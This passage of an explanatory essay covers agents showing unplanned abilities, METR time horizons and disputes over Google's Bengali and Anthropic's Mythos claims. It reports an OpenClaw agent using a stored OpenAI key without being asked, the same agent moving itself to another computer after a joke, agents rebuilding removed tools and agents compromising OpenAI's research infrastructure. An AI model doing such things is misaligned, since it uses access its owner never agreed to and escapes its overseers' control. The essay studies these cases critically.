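A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, objected that Anthropic had based its trend on "the absolute extreme tail of usage". One turn in a thousand may reflect the habits of a few enthusiasts, and a researcher who checks enough percentiles will probably find one that is rising. Nearly every percentile below the 99th had stayed about the same.

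Anthropic's explanation is that many new users were joining, and new users tend to give Claude less freedom. This would hold down the typical turn length even if each user gradually gave Claude more freedom. The explanation is plausible, but the best test would be to follow the same people over several months, and the published turn lengths cover everyone who used the product at the time.

The study found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. So they were still supervising it, but had mostly gone from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

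The rise in automatic approval may partly reflect which users stayed, as well as how their trust changed. The comparison included only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use a product that heavily probably liked it from the beginning.

The objection is strongest against claims about typical users. The rare long turns are still the most interesting place to look for unplanned abilities, because an agent that edits one line and stops after 45 seconds has little opportunity to do anything its user didn't expect.

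### How often people still step in

Long tasks became more common during 2026. By May, about a quarter of the individual users sampled for OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. This figure doesn't measure how regularly they did so or whether Codex succeeded.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives more detail on how much the company's own research staff use agents. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation on agents each day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

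These figures don't rely on one turn in a thousand, because the median describes an ordinary member of the group. But the group is unusual, since OpenAI's researchers have early access to its models and don't pay those prices themselves. Running time is also a poor measure of how much useful work an agent does, because someone can leave four agents running for eight hours and throw away most of the results.

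OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether its researchers' tasks had succeeded, leaving out the uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But a human still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

This makes the overhang look smaller for long tasks, because people helped with many of the successes. The agent might have succeeded in some of those cases without help, but a record of interventions doesn't show how many. When Anthropic looked at why people interrupted Claude Code, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrected a mistake, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others happened because the user had enough to continue alone or had changed the requirements.

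### The voice message in Marrakesh

Steinberger later created OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. It began in November 2025 as a much simpler program, which he wrote in an hour. The program passed his WhatsApp messages to Claude Code on his computer and sent back the answers. It only connected two existing products, although Fortune (2026) described it as a "model". He then spent a few more hours adding support for images.

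He then went to Marrakesh for a friend's birthday and used the agent to translate things and find restaurants. While walking around the city, he sent it a voice message without thinking. A typing indicator appeared, and he remembered that he hadn't built anything to handle audio. Then it replied. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Steinberger repeated the agent's explanation of what it had done:

1. It received a file whose name had no ending such as ".mp3" to identify the format.
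2. It examined the header, a short section at the start of a file, and found that the file contained audio in a format called Opus.
3. It converted the audio with FFmpeg, a common program for working with sound and video.
4. It looked for Whisper, OpenAI's program for turning speech into text, but Whisper wasn't installed.
5. It found an access key for OpenAI's online services on the computer.
6. It used curl, a program for sending data over the internet, to have OpenAI transcribe the recording.
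7. It read the transcript and answered the question.

In Steinberger's retelling, the agent wrote: "I found the OpenAI key and just used Curl to send the file".

The accounts agree that Steinberger had built no voice function and that the agent found the key and used an outside service to transcribe the recording, but they differ on the details. In OpenClaw Tutorials' *OpenClaw Interview (English transcript, verbatim)*, he says that the reply took nine or ten seconds and that the agent chose not to install Whisper because the download would have been slow. In Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger on Building Clawdbot* (2026), a summary of another interview, the reply takes five seconds and the agent tries to install Whisper but fails. Wallstreetcn's *The Father of OpenClaw* (2026) attributes the message to somebody else in one place and to Steinberger in another.

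In a similar case, described in Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, a reporter sent voice memos to an OpenClaw assistant and asked for transcripts. The assistant downloaded and installed transcription software, then saved the transcripts in a document.

### In what sense was it untrained?

Steinberger's product had no function for transcribing voice messages, but the agent drew on things its model had already learned. The training data almost certainly included explanations of file headers, FFmpeg and curl, which are common on the web, and OpenAI's published instructions for sending recordings to its transcription service.

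It is harder to say whether Claude received targeted training. Anthropic trains it to write software and use a command line, which often involves working out what an unfamiliar file is or finding another method when a program is missing. Perhaps nobody trained it to answer voice messages on WhatsApp, and the combination of steps looks untrained, but it had probably practised most of the steps individually.

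Steinberger's explanation is that to be good at programming, "you have to be really good at general purpose problem solving", and that this skill carries over to other areas. There is good evidence for some transfer, including the research on general skills described earlier, but the voice message isn't a strong example of it. Although Steinberger was asking about a restaurant, the obstacle was a file in an unknown format, which is an ordinary problem for a programmer.

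It is a better example of a latent ability. The same model could presumably have transcribed an unlabelled audio file in the same way if a programmer at a keyboard had given it one. Steinberger gave the model a new source of messages and let it run commands on a computer that had the right programs and a working key, but he didn't change the model itself. Earlier in 2025, Willison had quoted him as saying that he could mention a command-line program without explaining it and the agent would try it.

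Voice transcription soon became a planned function. OpenClaw was then called Clawdbot, and its documentation page *Audio / Voice Notes* (2025), dated 5 December, describes how to have each recording transcribed before it reaches the agent. The example uses OpenAI's service with an access key, much as the agent had done on its own. Someone who first tried the program after that would have had no reason to think the ability had once been a surprise.

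### Was the agent allowed to use the key?

An access key works like a password that also identifies whom to charge. According to Wallstreetcn's account of Steinberger's February 2026 interview with OpenAI, some people told him that the agent had used his key without permission. He disagreed, saying he had put the key in an environment variable, a setting that programs running on the computer can read, so that they could use it. Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger* (2026) reports the same answer.

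He had the right to give that permission because the computer and the key were his. He had also connected the agent so that nobody would be at the screen to approve each command, so he must have been willing to let it run some commands without asking. In a broad sense, then, the agent was authorised.

But the agent's ability to read the key didn't mean he had agreed to this use of it. He was surprised that the agent could handle the message, so he can't have decided beforehand that it should send the recording to another company. He incurred a tiny charge, and the consequences were otherwise trivial. They would be more serious if the recording contained a client's medical history, or if the key belonged to another department with its own spending rules.

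Asking first would have solved this, and agents often do ask. When Claude Code chose to stop in Anthropic's study, 12% of the time it was to request a missing password, key or other form of access. In Marrakesh, the agent had no need to stop because someone had left a key on the computer. Without the key, it would have had to ask, although the user's wishes could have been the same.

In a more extreme story from Stellar Moments' summary of the January interview, Steinberger joked that someone might steal his laptop, and the agent found his other computers through a private network and moved itself to one in London. He seems to have enjoyed this too, but it is harder to argue that he authorised it, since he was only joking.

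Another Hacker News commenter on Anthropic's study pointed out that the length of a session doesn't show whether an agent stayed within its authority, and proposed measuring what share of an agent's actions its user had explicitly permitted. That would be useful, but someone would have to decide what counts as explicit. This would be difficult for Steinberger's key, for example, because he had deliberately made it available without knowing what the agent would use it for.

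### Why testing misses combinations

Suppose an agent has ten tools and a job requires three different ones, used in a particular order. There are ten choices for the first tool, nine for the second and eight for the third:

10 × 9 × 8 = 720 sequences

The same tools can do different things depending on the order in which an agent uses them. For example, an agent that can read private documents and send messages can leak a document only if it reads the document before sending a message.

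| Tools available | Sequences of three different tools | Sequences of four different tools |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 720 | 5,040 |
| 11 | 990 | 7,920 |
| 20 | 6,840 | 116,280 |

Adding an eleventh tool to an assistant that has ten creates 270 new ordered sequences of three different tools. A developer who tests the new tool on its own tests none of them. This is one reason capability creep is hard to monitor. A command line with 1,000 programs allows nearly a billion such sequences.

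These counts exaggerate the problem in one way, because most sequences are useless. Instead of trying them all, testers can give the agent a goal, such as obtaining a password it shouldn't have, and see whether it finds a way to achieve it. That is much more practical, but it covers only the goals that testers think of. Before November 2025, a tester examining Steinberger's WhatsApp program would have had little reason to send it a voice message, since the program didn't support voice messages.

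Removing tools is also less effective than it sounds, because an agent that can write or download software can replace many of them. Steinberger later put his agent in a container, an isolated environment with very little software. According to Stellar Moments, the container had no curl, so the agent used a C compiler to build a crude version. The Scientific American reporter's assistant got its transcripts by installing a program.

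Limiting what an agent can reach is usually easier. If Steinberger had kept his OpenAI key off the computer, the agent might still have found a way to transcribe the message, but it could not have charged his account. Blocking internet access would have kept the recording on his machine, whatever sequence of programs the agent tried. Such limits can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training containers after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

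Anthropic argues that testing before release can't fully show how an agent will behave, because this also depends on the product around it and on how people use it. It therefore recommends monitoring agents after release as well. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but when other companies build agents on its models, it has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session. Its study therefore had to judge each of those agents' actions separately. Judged this way, the agent's handling of the voice message would have appeared as a file inspection, a conversion, a search for a key and an upload, none of them unusual for a coding agent.

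## Two company claims of untrained abilities: Google's Bengali and Anthropic's Mythos

Steinberger could tell that his agent had done something new because he knew what he had built. When a company announces that its model has gained an ability it wasn't trained for, outsiders find this harder to judge because the company holds most of the evidence. Two such announcements drew wide attention. In 2023, Google executives said on American television that a model had picked up Bengali. Critics could check this because Google had published a breakdown of the training data by language. In 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws without explicit training for it. Anthropic has published no comparable breakdown, so people still argue about where the skill came from.

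### Bengali on television

On 16 April 2023, CBS's *60 Minutes* showed a user typing questions in Bengali to a Google program, which answered in Bengali and English. Correspondent Scott Pelley said the program had adapted on its own to a language it was not trained to know. James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that after very little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali". The broadcast's transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, opens with talk of machines that teach themselves superhuman skills.

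CBS didn't name the program on air, but a spokesperson told The Daily Beast it was PaLM, the 2022 model whose translations were discussed earlier. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had already demonstrated its Bengali at a 2022 developer conference. According to BuzzFeed News, he said there that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations. He also said nobody had explicitly taught it to translate or to answer questions.

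Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, compared the broadcast with Google's paper on PaLM. The paper puts Bengali at 0.026% of the training data, so Pelley's statement was wrong. That share of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens is roughly 200 million tokens, enough to fill hundreds of books even at several tokens to a word.

Pichai's statement about parallel sentences was harder to check, because a table of languages doesn't show how many translations the data contains. AIwire (2023) reported that Mitchell accused Google of choosing to remain ignorant of what was in its training data. A month after the broadcast, Briakou and colleagues, a team that included Google researchers, reported finding 43,046 Bengali sentences paired with English translations, spread over about 16,000 passages. Their software makes mistakes, and they checked samples by hand only for French, so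 the true number could be quite different, but Pichai would be right only if all 43,046 pairs were mistakes.

Google's narrower defence is more credible. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. The spokesperson said Google had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate between them. Nobody has shown this to be false, so PaLM's Bengali translation counts as untrained under the definition used here.

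### How far a little Bengali went

Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. Results from Briakou and colleagues, who had PaLM translate 1,012 sentences from Wikipedia, give a partial answer. With no solved examples in the prompt, PaLM scored 30.8 on the 100-point BLEU scale when translating Bengali into English, compared with 44.9 for French. A test on encyclopaedia articles doesn't measure how well PaLM translates poetry, slang or a phone call between friends, so Manyika's "all" had no support.

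Still, PaLM's Bengali score was about two-thirds of its French score, even though its training data contained 133 times as many passages in French as in Bengali.

There was also some truth in Manyika's remark about prompting. The table shows how well PaLM translated the same sentences from English into Bengali with different prompts. The scores are in chrF, the measure used earlier for translation out of English.

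| How the prompt identified the language | Score | Answers that were in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| The code "BN:" | under 1 | under 1% |
| The English name, "Bengali:" | 27.8 | 66.5% |
| The language's own name, in Bengali script | 43.5 | 99.5% |
| The English name, after five solved examples | 47.2 | 100% |

Five sentences are too few to learn Bengali from. PaLM already had the vocabulary and grammar in its weights, and the examples showed it what kind of answer to produce. Google had found a latent ability, which was surprising, though less exciting than a program that learns a language by itself.

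PaLM probably learned much of what translation involves from languages with far more text, so it needed only a little Bengali text, mainly for the words and grammar. Related languages may have helped too. M. Alex O. Vasilescu, an MIT researcher who criticised the broadcast, named Assamese, Oriya and Hindi as languages that overlap with Bengali, and PaLM's data included about 1.4 million passages in Hindi. Nobody has tested this explanation on PaLM itself.

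Briakou and colleagues also tested smaller models on translation from Bengali into English, with five solved examples in the prompt. A model with one billion weights scored 0.3 BLEU, too low to be useful, and one with eight billion scored 5.8. When the researchers removed passages containing translations, in all languages, from the training data, the eight-billion-weight model's score fell to 2.8, so these stray translations accounted for about half of its small ability. The full PaLM, with 540 billion weights and much more training text, scored 35.4 on the same test. How much of that score depended on stray translations is unknown, because nobody has trained a model of that size without them.

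### Mythos Preview and software flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to large companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their programs before similar models became widely available. To follow the dispute about this model, we need to distinguish finding a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker might be able to use, from writing an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to do something forbidden. Many flaws never lead to a working exploit.

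*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about a month of testing by Anthropic, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unreported flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. It was also far better at writing exploits than an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

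Carlini and colleagues then write in the post, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skills to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and say the same improvements that help a model repair flaws also help it exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the page about the partnership with other companies, gives the same explanation. A model that understands complex software well enough to modify it can also find what is wrong with it.

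This mechanism is reasonable, and it matches the second and third steps of the argument set out at the start, in which upgrades raise general skills and a task that needs several of them becomes possible. But it isn't clear exactly what Anthropic is denying. The web is full of text about computer security, so the model must have encountered the subject in training. Anthropic presumably means that it chose no examples or rewards to teach these skills. Even then, a developer might reward a model for spotting and repairing security flaws, regard this as training in good programming, and truthfully say that it never trained the model to write exploits. Anthropic doesn't say in the post whether it did this.

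Some readers went beyond the statement's wording. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks. That would rule out practice at repairing flaws, but Anthropic's own sentence leaves that possibility open. The Bengali claim had grown similarly, from "nobody taught it to translate" at Google to "nobody trained it on Bengali" on CBS.

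### What the UK's tests found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had early access to Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports results on security puzzles in which a model must break into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

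AISI had also built two simulated networks, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, to test whether a model can complete a long attack. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, would take a person about 20 hours. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy of the model saved later in its development. The table gives the number of complete runs in ten attempts at each network.

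| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | 3 |

Counting only complete runs exaggerates the difference between models because it gives no credit for partial progress. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and the earlier Mythos checkpoint completed 22, a solid improvement over a model that could already do half the steps. By the formula for long tasks, a model needs a step accuracy of about 96.3% to finish all 32 steps three times in ten, and about 98.4% to finish six times in ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure such rates precisely.

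The two Mythos checkpoints had the same name, and AISI concluded that a notable jump in ability can happen without a new model release. A company that tests one checkpoint and releases a later one could miss a new ability.

AISI warns that its test networks are easier targets than real ones because they have no active defenders and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results show that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but not that it could break into a well-protected company.

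Progress had been fast before Mythos Preview. AISI estimates the length of security tasks, measured in expert working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the length by nearly three and nearly six, respectively. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

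It is hard to say how far above the trend the models were, because the test was no longer difficult enough for them. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with computation limited to a low level so that AISI could compare newer models with older ones. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

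The earlier trend does offer some support for Anthropic's explanation. Using METR's data, AISI put the doubling time for general software tasks at 4.2 months over roughly the same period, close to the 4.7 months for security. If training that improves programming skill also improves security skill, the two should improve at about the same pace, but they might also do so if developers had been training models hard on both.

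### The case for targeted training

Soon after the announcement, an AI researcher outside Anthropic proposed that most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on security tasks. The researcher had no inside information, inferred this from how developers usually get such results, and described the view as speculative and lightly held. It contradicts the natural reading of Anthropic's statement.

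1. Security is almost ideal for reinforcement learning. It is much easier for a computer to check that an exploit worked than to produce one, so the developer can reward success automatically.

2. Practice material is plentiful. The web offers a huge variety of open-source programs, which anyone can copy into an isolated computer and use as a target.

3. Anthropic already had most of the equipment. It trains models to write software inside isolated computers, and it had been testing its models' security skills for safety reasons. Turning those tests into training exercises would have taken little extra work.

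4. The gains were uneven. Mythos Preview improved enormously at security, considerably at programming and less in most other areas. In the researcher's experience, a sharp rise in one skill usually comes from targeted practice, while a larger model trained on more text tends to improve modestly at everything.

On this view, earlier training in programming still mattered, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes gets right. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which suggests that Anthropic's models had just begun to succeed occasionally. This agrees with the controlled experiments described earlier, in which reinforcement learning added most when the practice problems were just within a model's reach.

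The first three points show that Anthropic could easily have trained for this, but not that it did. A company worried about misuse also has a reason not to teach its models to write exploits, though it would have a reason to teach them to repair flaws.

The fourth point is the only one about Mythos Preview itself, and the evidence on it is mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, describes a striking leap on many tests, not only security tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis using an index that combines many kinds of test, concludes that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months. If Mythos Preview was much better in general, its improvement in security needs no special explanation. But a combined index can hide uneven gains, and it could also have risen because Anthropic trained the model hard on several kinds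 of test at once.

### Did Anthropic overstate the leap?

Part of the argument about where the skill came from depends on how large it was. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several security tests that spring, and some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and reached different conclusions about writing exploits and finding flaws.

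For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into one score and drew a trend line through the models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% range of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (90% range of one to five months). The ranges overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

Epoch AI traced the disagreement partly to the two checkpoints. Several comparisons had used the earlier one, which was close to GPT-5.5. For example, AISI recorded three complete runs for each. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was stronger. Some of the tests were also too easy to show a difference, since both models scored near the maximum.

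*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview produced an exploit of the most serious kind for 21 of them. None of the other models produced one for any of the flaws when they used the same software and limits. Most of the researchers who reported these results work on Anthropic's security team, but academics built the test and checked the results.

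The evidence on finding flaws is ambiguous. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model could explain the rise, but so could much harder searching with the same model, since Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their software. A security company called AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is presumably easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that the small models match Mythos Preview.

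The most useful comparison came from curl, the program Steinberger's agent had used to send off his voice message. Its maintainers had already searched it for flaws with several AI tools, so it was a fair test of what a newer model could add. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

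This makes the episode look more gradual than the headlines did. Skill at finding flaws had been growing for some time, and the sharp change came in writing exploits, which require many steps to work together. A general improvement in programming could produce that pattern, because a small gain at each step greatly raises the chance that the whole exploit works. Practice at writing exploits could also produce it, and we can't tell from the size of the leap which of them happened.

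### Testing whether an ability was trained

Better evidence would have to come from tests designed for the question. The two cases suggest four.

| Test | What it can reveal | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data | Whether the task was there, and whether someone chose it | The developer, or anyone if the data is public |
| Set tasks written after training ended | Whether the model was recalling answers | Anyone with access to the model |
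| Change the surface of the task | Whether success depends on familiar wording or layout | Anyone with access to the model |
| Train with and without the suspected material | Whether that material produced the ability | The developer, or outsiders on a smaller open model |

Searching the data settled the simplest question about Bengali within days, because Google had published the language table. Answering the question about parallel sentences required access to the data itself. For Mythos Preview, even the full training text wouldn't be enough, since the dispute is about reinforcement learning. Someone would have to see which tasks Anthropic set the model and what the company rewarded. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of public internet text, other datasets and computer-generated material, which doesn't help settle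 the dispute.

Anthropic's test relied on **new tasks**. Carlini and colleagues argued that if a model finds a flaw nobody knew about, it can't have read about that flaw in its training data. Cheng and colleagues applied the same idea to smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. They had models attack simulated copies of 12 cases, all reported after every model's training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12, within eight attempts at each. It stole $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next model.

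These results are good evidence against memorisation, but they can't rule out targeted training, which is meant to help a model solve problems it hasn't seen before. Anthropic's claims that Mythos Preview found unknown flaws and that nobody trained it to do so therefore need separate evidence, and the public has seen much more evidence for the first claim.

**Changing the surface** means keeping the task the same while altering how it looks. The code "FR:" worked well for getting PaLM to translate into French, and Briakou and colleagues found it introducing translations 177 times in the training data. They found no such use of "BN:" or of the Bengali name for Bengali. PaLM hardly ever answered in Bengali when prompted with "BN:", but the Bengali name worked very well. The failure with "BN:" therefore doesn't show that PaLM depended on wording it had seen. PaLM seems to have failed because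 it didn't identify the language, not because it couldn't translate.

A tester could rename everything in a program, rewrite the comments or translate the code into another programming language, while leaving the flaw in place. If Mythos Preview then no longer found the flaw, it had probably been relying on familiar text. If it still found the flaw, its skill would be fairly general, but a model can acquire a general skill from targeted practice as well as from ordinary programming.

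**Comparing models trained with and without the relevant material** comes closest to showing what caused an ability. For Bengali, this method showed that stray translations contributed to the ability in a small model. That result can't be assumed to hold for larger models, since the effect of stray translations on the major European languages shrank as models grew. Anthropic could run a similar experiment by training a smaller model with no security tasks, or by testing copies of Mythos Preview from before and after each stage of training, which it may well have.

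Outsiders can't do this with Mythos Preview, but they could test whether Anthropic's explanation is possible. They could take an open model that almost never writes a working exploit, then train one copy on ordinary programming and another on security tasks. If the copy trained on ordinary programming became much better at writing exploits, Anthropic's explanation would be more believable. If only the other copy improved, the case for targeted training would be stronger. Neither result would establish what Anthropic did. Anthropic could provide more direct evidence by letting an independent auditor read its list of training tasks, which it could do without publishing the data.

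## The time-horizon chart: the same progress looks steady or steep depending on the scale

To show how quickly AI abilities have arrived, people most often cite METR's time-horizon chart. It plots each leading model's release date against the length of task that the model can complete half the time. Two versions of the chart plot the same numbers on different scales. On one, the points lie close to a straight line from 2019 to 2026. On the other, they stay almost flat for five years and then rise steeply.

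### How METR measures a time horizon

METR chose to measure task length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single step, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains. The formula linking step accuracy to task length would predict this pattern.

To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them roughly the same instructions and equipment as the AI agents, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour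 task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

METR then has an agent attempt each task several times, about eight in the original study and six now, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. The formula in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* can be written as

**p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

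where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Suppose that h is one hour and β is 1. The agent then succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons appeared earlier, came close to this pattern.

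A two-hour horizon refers to human working time, though people often misread it as the agent's, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, so the horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance at each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when GPT-5 tried tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

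### From two seconds to a working week

The table lists some of the leading models. METR has revised its tasks and methods, so the last column gives the version each estimate comes from.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – | 2025 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – | 2025 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – | 2025 |
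| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | January 2026 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours (January) | March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | March 2026 |
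| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – | November 2026 |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 293, and for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a new set that includes much longer tasks.

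How fast the horizon has grown depends on where the measurement begins.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days, or about 7 months | 3.4 times |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months, or about 110 days | 10 times |

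The first and last rows suggest that progress has become twice as fast. But the November figure is slower than the one METR gave in January for models since 2024, so it isn't evidence of a further speed-up during 2026. (Some press reports say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. That matches the trend since 2023, not the seven months METR first announced.)

The choice of tasks also affects the chart. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January update, enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. Revisions like these shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

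People who followed the chart as it grew didn't see a leap. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 185 days in 2024. He had thought much faster progress was possible, and he noted that the improvement had come without very large jumps.

### Thirteen doublings or seven hours

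Here are two stretches of the same series, measured in two ways.

| Step | In doublings | In hours | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.1 | 4.9 | Nearly seven years |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 | 7.1 | About ten weeks |

METR usually draws its chart on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same distance. On that axis, the step to Opus 4.6 is a tenth as large as all earlier progress combined. On an ordinary axis marked in hours, the step is nearly one and a half times as large as all earlier progress. Taking hours literally as a measure of ability would mean that one minor version of Claude added more than all previous AI development.

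The size of the jump also depends on the success rate used. At 80% reliability, the increase in time horizon from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was only about 40% as large as all earlier gains combined, even when measured in hours.

Some of the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is still visible on the logarithmic axis. Until then, the time horizon had doubled about every six months on average, and 1.3 doublings in ten weeks is roughly three times as fast. But Opus 4.6's true horizon could plausibly have been anywhere from 5.3 hours, barely better than Opus 4.5, to 66 hours, nearly four doublings ahead. METR points out that errors in these estimates tend to be correlated, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate. The comparison between the two models is therefore somewhat more certain than their separate intervals suggest, though still imprecise. If GPT-6 Astra's working week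 means 40 hours, the next 1.7 doublings took about seven months, so part of the apparent leap in February may have been noise.

Progress over the same years looks steadier in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many standard tests into one score for each model. The scores of leading models have risen in a fairly straight line. The index uses almost the same mathematics as METR. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on its capability minus the test's difficulty, passed through an S-shaped curve. In METR's formula, the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the agent's horizon minus the logarithm of the task's length, passed through the same curve. The logarithm of the horizon therefore corresponds to capability in the index. Progress looks steady on a chart of that logarithm but curves upwards on a chart of the horizon in hours.

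The index is also only one possible scale. On its S-shaped curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a typical test counts as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. Epoch AI chose that curve by convention, and other curves would fit the test results about as well while spacing the models differently. The zero point is arbitrary too, so the index can't show that one model is twice as capable as another. GPT-5 scored 2.7 when the index began and scores 150 now because Epoch AI changed the units.

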